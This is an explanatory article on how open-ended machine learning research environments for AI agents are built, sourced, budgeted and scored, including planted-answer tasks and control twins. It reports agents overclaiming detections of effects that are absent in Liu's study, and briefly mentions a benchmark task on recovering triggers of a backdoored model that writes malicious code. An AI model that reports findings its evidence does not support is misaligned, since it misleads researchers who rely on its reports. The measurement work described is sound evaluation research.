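# Open-Ended Machine Learning Research Environments Without Fixed Correct Answers

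## What counts as open-ended machine learning research?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs improve by training on data instead of following hand-written rules. Most research in the field is experimental. People train models or ask them questions, measure the results, and debate the reasons for them. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is an AI model that works in steps, running code and using tools on its own to complete a task.

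An open-ended research environment tests how well agents do research. The designers give an agent a question, or only a topic, along with computing power and a time limit, and ask it for a finding, with no correct answer set in advance.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces automated research back to the Robot Scientist programme, which ran the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics two decades ago, and to software that searched automatically for good model designs. The model-design software worked inside narrow search spaces where a program could check every success. Agents built on large language models (AI models that read and write text) can attempt almost any kind of computational study, but they have no comparable automatic check on their results.

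Interest in the topic has grown because many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that little evidence shows AI systems can do the open-ended part of that work, since most tests give the agent a fixed metric to improve.

### The parts of a study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model answers less accurately when the fact it needs is in the middle of a long text. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, a guess precise enough to be proved wrong, such as that accuracy is highest when the fact comes at the beginning or end.

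A researcher could collect a few hundred questions and pair each with twenty documents, only one of which contains the answer. They could put that document first, then fifth, then tenth, and so on to the end, and count the correct answers at each position.

Controls rule out other explanations. The questions, the documents and the wording must stay the same while the position changes, or a drop in accuracy might come from harder questions. Asking every question once with no documents also helps, because the model may be able to answer some without them.

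A baseline is the existing method against which researchers compare a new one. It matters once somebody proposes a fix, such as a program that moves the most promising documents to the front before the model reads them. The fix has to work better than leaving the documents in their original order, and it should also beat the best existing fix.

Chance also affects results. Training a model starts from random numbers set by a seed, so the same recipe gives somewhat different results from seed to seed. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a training contest that the AI company held among 18 models in 2026, a record counted only if the average of eight runs on fixed seeds beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Even the same recipe on the same seed gave slightly different results there, because the graphics processors (GPUs)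 that do the arithmetic are not fully deterministic. The position study involves no training, but its results also depend on chance, such as which wrong documents surround the right one.

Finally, the conclusion should claim no more than the runs support. For example, a curve from three models on one kind of question does not justify a claim about language models in general.

### The parts of an environment

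*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a triple (R, T, g), which an agent may attempt under a budget B. R is the starter repository of code and data, T is the task description, and g is the grader. One task concerns the tokenisation of materials science texts, which means splitting them into the units a model reads. The repository holds the datasets and the existing methods. The description sets the goal of raising scores on 12 sub-tasks and includes a results table with blanks for the agent's method. The grader computes the scores, and the agent has 12 hours and $10 of paid model use.

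The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer with the necessary software already installed, so runs are less likely to fail because of a missing library. Before using a task, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the original paper's method back into the repository and confirmed that it came close to the published scores. They also checked that the repository the agent sees contains no hints of that method.

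Two other parts are easy to overlook, the scaffold and the evaluator. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In Prime Intellect's contest, where fewer training steps are better, the model Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with one scaffold and 2,974 with another, though the contest is noisy enough that some of the difference may be chance. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, counts the evaluator as part of the research system, because a reported gain can be trusted only as far as the score matches the quality it stands for.

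### From replication to a bare topic

Designers make a task more or less open by choosing what to fix before the agent starts. They can fix the question, the method, the metric (the number that measures success) and the answer.

| Task | Question | Method | Metric | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate a known paper | Given | Given | Given | Published, and usually in the agent's hands |
| Improve a fixed metric | Given, as a goal | Open | Given | None needed; the score decides |
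| Answer a question whose answer is hidden | Given | Open | Usually given | Published, but withheld |
| Follow a direction with success conditions | Given | Open within limits | Sometimes given | None |
| Answer a question with no answer key | Given | Open | Open | None |
| Work on a bare topic | Open | Open | Open | None |

The position question can pass through all six.

**Replication** tests engineering and leaves the agent the least to decide. In CORE-Bench, a 2024 test that Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, agents reproduce published studies from the original code and data. For the position question, the agent would receive the paper, code and documents, and a program would check whether the agent's accuracy at each position matches the published figures. RExBench, in the same survey, is slightly more open-ended. Agents implement 12 extensions to published papers, but human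 experts supply the hypotheses and instructions.

**Improving a fixed metric** is a task that specifies the metric but leaves the method to the agent. The ResearchGym tasks come from five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. The designers kept each paper's datasets, evaluation scripts and baselines but removed the method it proposed, so the agent can try anything. They divide the agent's score by the withheld method's score, so 1.0 means a match and anything higher means the agent did better than the paper. An agent working on the position problem might read: "Raise this model's accuracy on questions whose answer lies in the middle of the text. The best existing method scores 55%." A script would then grade the result on unseen questions.

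**A question with a hidden answer** requires a finding instead of a score. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes one such question from the published paper *Lost in the Middle*: how does the position of the relevant document affect accuracy? Agents are told which data to use and how to measure success, but they must design the experiment themselves. The grader compares their conclusions with the published one, that accuracy is highest when the relevant document comes at the start or the end and lowest in between.

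**A direction with success conditions** has no known answer, but it specifies what a successful result must contain. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to list these conditions. About half of the 15 directions have no single metric to optimise; one is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. A position task in this style might read: "Find out whether the dip in the middle comes from the order of documents in the training data. Keep the twenty-document set-up, test at least three models, include a run without documents, and make every number traceable to a log." The grader checks each condition separately, and a well-supported "no" could pass as easily as a well-supported "yes".

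**A question with no answer key** also has no list of conditions. The agent might see only the question "Why do language models miss facts in the middle of long texts?" Someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether the evidence supports the agent's answer and whether the answer is worth having. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors review the result.

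Some environments give the agent only **a bare topic**, such as "long-context language models". The agent chooses the question and could study speed or memory use, for example, so the grader has to judge that choice as well as the work. MLR-Bench offers 201 topics drawn from research workshops and uses an AI model with a written rubric for grading.

Strictly, a task is open-ended when no single known answer or fixed metric determines how well the agent did. This covers research directions with success conditions, questions without an answer key, and bare topics. Tasks that ask the agent to rediscover a hidden finding are a hybrid, because only the grader has the answer, and the field classifies them inconsistently. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) labels 70 of its 100 tasks "open-ended discovery", although each has a human reference result, because the environment gives the agent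 no signal of whether it is getting closer. Kirgis and colleagues instead classify by grading, and their main table lists MLR-Bench among the automatically verifiable tests, next to the replication benchmarks.

Open-endedness is also different from autonomy. The 0-to-5 scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) measures how much humans intervene, not the merit of the work. An agent can run alone for a week on a fully specified metric, and a researcher can closely supervise an agent that is exploring a vague question.

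Open-ended tasks are still a minority. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) sorts its tasks into four stages by how much independence they require, with 32% in the most closely guided stage and 13% in the open-ended stage.

### What agents have done with a fixed metric

Kirgis and colleagues want more open-ended tests but grant that automatic scoring against a fixed metric is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. Such scoring also helps the agent while it works by giving it numerical feedback on every attempt. Ding and colleagues note that the clearest audited successes of research by language models pair the model with an automatic verifier, as in systems that propose programs and keep only those that pass an executable test.

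Training-speed contests are the best-known example. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a 124-million-parameter language model until its loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls to 3.28 on text held back from training. In the optimiser track, competitors may change only the training procedure, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better one needed only 2,930.

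By the time of Prime Intellect's larger contest, which had 153 runs and gave the agents no internet access, someone had submitted a claim to a new human record of 2,600 steps. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 after almost nine days, which closes (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600), or 81.7%, of the gap. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature. In April, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found four records in the speedrun's official history that credit an AI agent alongside a human. It similarly judged the agents' contributions so far to be relatively shallow (METR, 2026).

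The second 2026 result has a wider margin. Anthropic had its Claude models work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The metric was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder reported that the results did not carry over to production.

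A later experiment at Anthropic partly addressed that weakness. Agents trained models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, and their best methods also worked on tests withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. Those averages overstate the agents' advantage. The best agent method outperformed the best human proposal by only 20%, and the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their submissions after seeing a score, while the agent submitted more than 150 attempts in a single run. Anthropic treats the result less as a direct comparison than as support for having agents find promising methods and humans refine them.

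Results like these are hard to judge because, as METR (2026) pointed out in July, agents' contributions to optimisation problems are difficult to weigh against human effort, and successes are more likely to be reported. ResearchGym counted every run. An agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, beat the supplied baselines in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the published method. Today's agents are much stronger, but their best runs are still better than their typical ones. Prime Intellect ran most models on at least three seeds for a day and then continued the best run, so its league table shows what each model can reach, which may be well above its usual result.

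### What the metric leaves out

Hill-climbing means making changes and keeping those that raise the score. Kirgis and colleagues list what an agent cannot do this way: choose a set of hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start again. An agent told to raise accuracy in the middle of the text never has to ask whether position really causes the errors or whether accuracy is the right thing to measure.

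*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) documents the same gap in practical use and calls it metric fixation. The agent could change only the training settings, and it never questioned the metric it was optimising. Reporting several metrics, explaining why each one mattered and having people check the results between runs helped but did not eliminate the problem, and the system could not run without human attention.

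Some kinds of finding do not come with a metric, so a test suite made only of fixed metrics leaves out whole types of research as well as particular skills. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the 30 tasks with an explicit target all extend a method, correct one or carry it into a new setting. The tasks about explaining a mechanism, reconciling conflicting results, overturning a consensus or finding a scaling relation are all open-ended. The paper reports the two groups separately for this reason.

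Fixed-metric contests also involve judgement. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had similar ideas and that the stronger ones ran better experiments, repeating borderline results on more seeds and going back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had earned it the previous record, after a new change made them useless. This was a kind of backtracking, but the agent could tell from its score when to do it. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had only critical reviews to go on, and neither abandoned its approach and started afresh.

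Open tasks do test these decisions, but they are harder to grade. Graders must know the question and be able to spend days on a review, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The finished work is also harder to trust. Ding and colleagues warn that a complete manuscript may rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. The cause of a low grade may also be unclear. Akhbari splits the common complaint that agents lack "taste" into two faults with different remedies: the system rarely proposes anything novel, or the score that guides it is a poor measure of quality.

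### Does AI development need open-ended research?

It is disputed how much this matters for the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's alignment researchers see the weak-to-strong result as grounds for optimism. They think the bottleneck in Anthropic's alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can raise their scores without overfitting, that is, without learning the quirks of the test. If the same holds for the rest of AI development, agents that only optimise could automate much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is already speeding up the company's development work, but does not claim that AI can design its successor unaided.

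Some of the evidence for that view uses "open-ended" in a looser sense. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a report on Anthropic's figures, Claude's success rate on open-ended coding problems rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Kirgis and colleagues note that these are coding sessions in which a language model judged the outcome. A programming request with many acceptable solutions is very different from a research question that nobody has answered. On research itself, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of work up to June, finds that AI is strong on structured tasks with tools but fragile on novel ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement.

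Kirgis and colleagues do not claim to know which side is right. They write that nobody has established how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on hill-climbing toward well-specified goals, and that the skills they test may not be the ones that matter most. They disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Anthropic sells the models whose research ability it reports.

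The two positions are closer than they look, because someone still has to decide which metric captures a goal. That decision has no fixed correct answer, and according to Anthropic, its researchers still make it. The company faced this difficulty in a later experiment, because some alignment failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists.

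## Where do affordable open questions come from?

Most research questions are unsuitable for an open-ended test. A usable question must be unanswered, or at least the agent must have no way of knowing the answer or finding it online. The agent must be able to answer the question within its computing and time limits. The question should also be worth answering, and somebody must be able to grade the result.

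The position question from the previous section takes little compute and is easy to grade, but it is no longer open. *Lost in the Middle* answered it, and any agent with a search tool can find that paper.

The conditions also conflict. The newer a question is, the fewer people know it well enough to grade an answer. Important questions attract researchers, who publish answers, and many of those still open need more computing power than is available in a test.

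### Calls for papers and surveys

Machine learning conferences host workshops, small meetings on one theme, and the organisers publish an overview of the topics they want papers on. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) went through the overviews from three years of workshops at three leading conferences, dropped duplicates and incomplete descriptions, and turned 201 overviews into tasks. These overviews are plentiful, recent and written by people who know the field.

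A call for papers names an area and leaves the agent to find the question. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research proposals, includes a 2025 workshop on AI agents for science. The call has four themes, ranging from system design to ethics and reproducibility, and according to the task file, it names no single bottleneck. A call also doesn't indicate how much work an answer would take. Chen and colleagues hand-picked only ten of their 201 tasks for experiments to keep the work manageable, and seven of the ten fall under "trustworthy AI".

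Survey papers are a more specific source, because they often list open problems, though somebody may have solved a problem since the survey was published. One *AlphaIdeaBench* task, based on a survey of how models use software tools, lists four challenges, such as choosing among thousands of tools when their documentation is too long for the model to read at once. The proposal must address at least one. The designers limit resources by giving every proposal the same imaginary budget of four A100 GPUs, 200 GPU-hours, $200 of paid model use, 40 hours of human annotation and eight weeks. The agent has to include a plan for staying within it.

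### Competitions

Organisers of conference competitions have already chosen a problem they consider important, collected the data, fixed a metric for grading entries and published the scores of human entrants. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) gave agents competition tasks with instructions, data and an example output, but no starter code, to encourage problem-solving.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, did supply starter code, along with a simple baseline. Their seven tasks are:

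- merging several language models into one
- recovering the hidden phrases that make a sabotaged model write malicious code
- locating actions in videos
- predicting rainfall from satellite images
- making a model forget part of its training data
- recommending a shopper's next product
- learning to recognise new kinds of image from a few examples

Zhang and colleagues kept only competitions that required a new method, rejecting problems that a standard algorithm, clever prompting or a brute-force search over settings would solve. Each competition also needed public code, data and evaluation procedures that were cheap to run. Many failed because newer general-purpose models had already solved them, their evaluation code was missing or broken, or they judged entries qualitatively instead of with a numerical score. Dropping the qualitative ones makes sense for an automatic benchmark, but those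 competitions may be the closest to open-ended research.

The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry that the agent closes:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline)

Zhang and colleagues gave agents five hours per attempt, or ten for rainfall, and reported the best of eight attempts. The strongest agent, which used a Gemini model from late 2024, closed 9.3% of the gap on average. Most of that came from rainfall, where it scored 43.1, compared with an average of 3.7 on the other six tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that high rainfall scores reflect similar solutions that were already online. The agent's next-best result, 12.9, came on the sabotaged-model task, where the baseline did little better than guessing.

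Human ideas did not reliably help either. An agent built on GPT-4o averaged 5.4 on its own and 3.5 when given ideas from top entries and leading papers. These models are about two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The rainfall result is still a warning that a competition that was hard for its entrants can be easy for a model that has seen their solutions. Zhang and colleagues plan to add new competitions and retire old ones as agents master them.

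### Published papers with the method removed

Garikaparthi and colleagues started ResearchGym with 1,387 papers that four leading conferences had singled out in 2025. A language model extracted facts from each, such as whether the code was public and how much GPU memory the experiments needed, and the researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand. They then dropped surveys, analyses and theory, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory. This left 90 papers. The researchers reviewed these manually, chose five, and divided them into 39 sub-tasks. Most sub-tasks test the same method on another dataset or in another setting.

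The manual review found problems that the automatic filters had missed. One paper measured memory use and speed on one small device, so its baselines would not apply to other hardware. Another relied on more than 300 GB of data behind an access form. A third needed models with seven billion parameters, which would fit in memory only after compression that changed the baseline scores. The researchers also removed some papers that had improved on their baselines by only a point or two. Even so, two of the five remaining papers improve on their baselines by only about one point on their main sub-task, which leaves an agent little room to show progress.

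Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to limit contamination, the risk that a model has already seen the answer. They chose conference proceedings released after January 2025, months after GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024. Two of the papers had appeared as drafts in October 2024, just after that cutoff. They also restricted web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers.

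The GPT-5 agent beat the baselines in 1 of 15 runs and completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In its one win, the task was to explain a model's predictions about time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one metric, against 0.463 for the published method, but 0.525 on the other, below the baseline's 0.573. The run counts as a win because the researchers average the two metrics.

Progress levelled off after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement. The researchers also told the agent the main idea of the withheld method. In two tasks it implemented the idea and still fell short of the baseline, so they concluded that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. This may no longer be true. In the shadow evaluations of mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents using Claude Opus 4.8 could do all the engineering but not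 the research.

Starter code can also unintentionally narrow a question. One ResearchGym task is to teach a model new image categories without making it forget the old ones. Its repository contains LoRA, which adapts a large model by training small add-on matrices, because one of the baselines uses it. Garikaparthi and colleagues worried that this might steer agents towards similar ideas. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined LoRA with a penalty for changing important weights.

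ResearchGym and MLRC-Bench both score agents against fixed metrics, so neither is strictly open-ended. They are relevant because taking open questions from published work raises the same problems of cost, data access and leaked answers, and both teams recorded what they rejected. FIRE-Bench, where agents try to rediscover a published finding, filters papers in a similar way, but Wang and colleagues looked for analyses of how language models behave and excluded new architectures and training algorithms.

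### Questions that are not yet in print

Drawing questions from unpublished manuscripts avoids contamination, because the findings are neither online nor in any model's training data. For their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues took one question from each of two such manuscripts. The researchers who wrote the manuscripts phrased the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets that seemed sufficient.

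The supply of these questions depends on authors who will share unfinished work and then grade an agent's attempt at it. A question may also be harder for the agent than it was for the authors, who spent far longer than the agent's six days and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues chose manuscripts that represent empirical work at top conferences, and they warn that their findings might not carry over to more incremental research.

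Scientists can also supply questions they have not started on. Lee and colleagues looked for papers whose first or last author would take part and whose experiments ran entirely on computers. Ten scientists supplied 15 research directions, each of which had to be worth publishing if done well. An AI model drafted the task files, and the scientists made 112 edits. This method produces questions an expert cares about, but their novelty depends on how well that expert knows the literature.

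### Questions that agents choose

An agent can also pose its own questions, which gives designers an unlimited supply without any work on their part. Posing questions is part of the research ability that a test should measure. But the results are hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a weak paper may then reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both.

Agents have often chosen dull questions. Chen and colleagues found that many papers in their tests combined existing methods without addressing a new problem. One combined two ways of estimating a model's uncertainty without explaining why. Model judges scored ideas from six models on all 201 topics, rating them well on significance but lower on novelty and feasibility. The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but any agent that picks its own question can pick an easy one.

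### What the runs cost

The budgets differ by more than a factor of a thousand. The last column covers only payment for the AI model, not hardware or graders.

| Environment | Hardware | Hours per run | Model use per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | One GPU with 16 or 48 GB | 5, or 10 for rainfall | About $2 |
| FIRE-Bench, by Wang and colleagues | Eight 80 GB GPUs | No limit; most under 1 | Under $13 |
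| ResearchGym, by Garikaparthi and colleagues | One 80 GB GPU | 12, or 24 if extended | Up to $10, or $20 if extended |
| Into the Unknown, by Lee and colleagues | Eight H200 GPUs, or one 32-thread processor | No limit; about 14 on average | No cap |
| Shadow evaluations, by Kirgis and colleagues | A virtual machine and rented GPUs | 144 | Up to $3,000 |

The MLRC-Bench dollar figure comes from a comparison of benchmarks by Garikaparthi and colleagues.

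Suppose a team wants to compare five agents on 20 questions, running each agent three times per question to allow for luck. That makes 5 × 20 × 3 = 300 runs. At the shadow evaluations' budget of $3,000 per run, they would cost $900,000. At ResearchGym's limit of $10 per run, they would cost $3,000.

The actual cost might be lower, because agents do not always spend their full budgets. The two main shadow runs used just over a third and about 40% of theirs, and at those rates the total would be between $300,000 and $360,000. But a third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. GPU rental and the experts' time would cost extra. If each manuscript's authors did the grading, every team would have to review 15 papers on its own question.

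Dropping the repeat runs would cut the bill to $300,000 but make the results much less reliable. In ResearchGym's image-category task, the GPT-5 agent's best run reached 80% accuracy, while its average over three runs was 31%. A team that could afford only one run per question might have judged the agent strong or very weak, depending on which run it got.

### What a budget leaves out

These prices push designers towards small questions. FIRE-Bench's core tasks all study existing language models, and each study had to be repeatable within 24 hours on modest hardware, without large-scale training. Querying an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one. A low budget does not always favour analysis, since ResearchGym excluded analysis papers because its grader needs a number to compare. But a test that requires a finding and must run on a low budget will tend to consist of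 analyses of existing models. Both approaches leave out questions that only long training runs or very large models can answer, and those are probably important to AI companies.

Limiting a test to tasks that need little computing can change which weaknesses it reveals. On FIRE-Bench's core tasks, most errors came from planning the study and drawing conclusions. Wang and colleagues also tried five tasks on the inner workings of neural networks, some of which needed more computing. One GPT-5 agent ran over its 60-minute budget on three of them, and the main source of failure shifted to writing and running the experiments. A test that needs little computing may therefore make agents look better at engineering than they would be on a larger project.

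Agents can also shrink a question more than the budget requires. In the main shadow runs, they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and gave up on the ideas quickly, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A question stops being open once somebody publishes the answer. One of the two manuscripts in the shadow evaluations is now public, so a new agent with web access could look up its findings. ResearchGym's five papers were not in GPT-5's training data, but models with later training data may have been trained on all of them, and blocking web addresses does not remove what a model has memorized. Any scientist could also pursue one of the 15 follow-up directions and publish the answer.

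Publishing the results of a test can also spoil its questions. Lee and colleagues let agents use the internet and have released the agents' work records and papers, so a later agent could read earlier attempts at the same task. Kirgis and colleagues have withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the manuscript that is still unpublished.

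## Can a planted answer make discovery scoreable?

Designers can get around leaked answers and scarce graders by building an effect, flaw or rule into a task and hiding it. The agent cannot look up this planted ground truth because nobody has published it, and the grader knows what there is to find.

### How to plant an answer

Suppose the designers want to test whether an agent can explain why a model misses facts in the middle of long texts. They could proceed like this:

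1. Choose a cause. The model will overlook any document longer than 300 words.
2. Build it in. The designers train a small model to ignore long documents, then arrange the test data so that long documents usually fall in the middle.
3. Hide it. The agent receives the finished model and the data, but no record of the training.
4. Ask an open question: "Why does this model miss facts in the middle?"
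5. Score the report on whether it names document length as the cause.

An agent that only plots accuracy against position will wrongly conclude that position is the cause. To find the planted cause, document length, it has to test long documents at the ends and short ones in the middle. Designers can also plant an answer in a dataset by adding a relationship between two columns, or in a simulated world by writing its laws.

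In the last step, a program can check a number or a choice from a list, but if the report is free text, a person or a model judge has to decide whether it names the planted cause.

### The control twin

A control twin is a copy of the task with nothing planted in it. Without one, an agent that always reports an effect would get a perfect score.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often agents report effects that are not there. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might predict them. It built a forecasting model and judged whether that model would forecast better than the average of all past returns. One series predicted returns in 80 samples, explaining only 1% of their variation, and none did in another 110. Liu also ran a conventional statistical test on the same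 samples, corrected for trying nine predictors.

The table shows how often each agent claimed success. For the last two columns, the instructions included an extra sentence telling agents to claim success only if the evidence passed a 5% significance test that accounted for every model they had tried.

| | Nothing planted | Weak predictor planted | Nothing planted, 5% rule | Weak predictor planted, 5% rule |
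|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | Not run | Not run |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | | |

Terra detects more of the planted samples than Opus or Sol, but it also makes more false claims. Subtracting false claims from detections leaves 40 points for Terra, 40 for Opus and 41 for Sol, so the ranking on planted samples alone mostly reflects how readily each agent claims a detection. Liu made a more careful comparison by loosening the conventional test until it raised as many false alarms as each agent. On that comparison, none of the three commercial agents clearly beat the test, and Qwen3-32B did clearly worse.

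The 5% rule removed almost all the false claims, but also many of the true ones. Some of the drop may be noise, since Terra's detection rate was 71% instead of 84% when Liu reran it without the rule. Sol's fall to 6% is far too large to be noise. If models were ranked only by false alarms, Sol would come first under the rule, even though it detected almost nothing.

Control twins are also useful for real data, where nobody knows the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) took 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and made twins by shuffling every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. An agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex answered 100 times on the real data and 100 times on the shuffled data, using a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

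A "yes" required the average answer on the real data to be reliably above 50 and the two sets of answers to overlap by less than 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the sets are identical. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, about schools, averaged 55.8, but its overlap was 0.28. A single run of the agent on that dataset could have produced a confident yes.

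In the same datasets, Rewolinski and colleagues also planted signals that explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation in the outcome. The agent's answers generally rose with the strength of the signal. They fell in two datasets, where the question was about an effect in one direction and the signal ran in the opposite direction.

### How large should the effect be?

If the planted effect is too small for the agent's budget, finding it is a matter of luck. If it is very large, any agent that draws a chart will see it. Designers can work out the size in advance with a standard formula for comparing two averages:

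n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of seeds per arm (each of the two sets of runs that the agent compares), σ is the standard deviation of results across seeds, and δ is the size of the planted effect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning that the experiment detects a real effect four times out of five.

With n seeds per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ × √(2/n). For 80% of experiments to pass the significance threshold, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that standard deviation. Solving for n gives the formula.

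If the spread and the planted effect are both 1 point, n = 2 × 7.84 × 1 / 1 = 15.7, or about 16 seeds per arm. For a 2-point effect, n = 15.7 / 4 = 3.9, or about 4. The formula assumes that the agent already knows the spread. If the agent has to estimate it from the same runs, the usual t-test requires 17 seeds per arm for the 1-point effect and 6 for the 2-point effect.

At one GPU-hour per run, detecting the 1-point effect takes 32 hours for both arms, which exceeds ResearchGym's 12-hour limit, while detecting the 2-point effect takes 8 hours. An agent that could run only five seeds per arm would detect the 1-point effect about 35% of the time, so a low score would be weak evidence about its research ability.

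Larger improvements can be much easier to detect. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) planted improvements of known size in tests of defences for AI agents. With four runs per arm, a statistical test on one model detected a 1-point improvement 10% of the time, a 3-point improvement 65% of the time and a 5-point improvement every time. Single runs are risky because two runs of the same system can differ enough to look like an effect. In one set-up with a single run per arm and nothing planted, a test reported an effect in 22% of comparisons.

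### Simulated worlds

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) is a suite of 27 families of simulated experiments, from logic puzzles to physics and chemistry. For each task, a program creates a hidden system, such as a circuit with a fault. The agent runs experiments on it within a budget and commits to an answer, which another program checks. In the easiest group-testing task, one of 32 samples is contaminated and the agent has five tests, each of which shows whether a chosen group contains it. Five tests can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, so the agent has to halve the suspects every time.

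Lorup includes a difficulty level only if tests with scripted players show that it rewards reasoning. On 64 trial tasks, an "oracle" that tracks every explanation still consistent with the evidence must succeed at least 75% of the time. The best script that skips the reasoning may succeed at most 25% of the time, and scripts that use particular shortcuts at most 35%.

The results for the 15 main families come in three groups, and each figure is the share of tasks solved.

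| Group | What the agent faces | Oracle | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | One hidden system, one answer | 98% | 100% | 58% | 36% |
| Harder | One answer, but more possible explanations or an extra step of inference | 92% | 88% | 37% | 8% |
| Long-horizon | Three, five, or eight or more answers about one system, all of which must be right | 93% | 81% | 32% | 9% |

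Sol's figures come from a pilot with only 42 to 45 tasks per group. Flash's figures partly reflect Lorup's cap on how much the model could write per step. On 84 of the harder and long-horizon tasks, Flash solved 32 under the cap and 57 at its maximum effort with a much larger limit. Sol solved 71 of the same tasks, and the oracle solved 79.

The long-horizon group tests memory and planning as well as inference. In the eight-stage tasks, old results disappear from view and the agent has to keep notes. Sol solved 8 of 14, and the oracle solved 13. Lorup then tried even longer versions and examined 32 of Sol's failures. In 29 of them, Sol had written fewer notes than its notebook could hold.

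A low score can also come from choosing poor experiments or from misreading good ones. To separate these causes, Lorup ran every permitted experiment in a fixed order and let the oracle analyse the results. In the task family about distinguishing reaction mechanisms, this solved nearly every core task, so the difficulty there lies in the analysis. In the family about guessing a hidden rule, it solved at most 28%, so the agent has to choose its experiments well.

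None of the three groups tests whether an agent can choose its own question. The agent sees the goal, the permitted experiments and the full scoring rule, and each task has a known answer, so these tasks are not strictly open-ended.

Designers can also add an effect to an existing scientific task. Triage-PiEvo is a research system that keeps a list of scientific principles and revises it only when a surprising result passes three checks: a repeat measurement, a measurement through an independent channel, and a test on new cases. Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, tested it on four search problems, such as finding better superconductors. They planted two kinds of mechanism in the function that scores each candidate:

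- a step, where the score jumps once one design variable passes a threshold
- an interaction, where the score peaks when two variables take particular values together

For each kind, Li and colleagues used four tasks, three versions of the mechanism and six seeds, giving 72 trials per kind and 144 in total. A trial counted as a success if a surprising result led the system to accept a new principle within 24 rounds. The full system succeeded in all 144 trials, compared with 87.5% with the checks removed and 83.3% for its predecessor.

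They paired these trials with 96 cases in which the surprise came from a fault, such as random noise or a badly calibrated instrument. These cases serve as control twins, because the right response is to leave the principles unchanged. The full system accepted none of the false results, and the other two accepted all of them.

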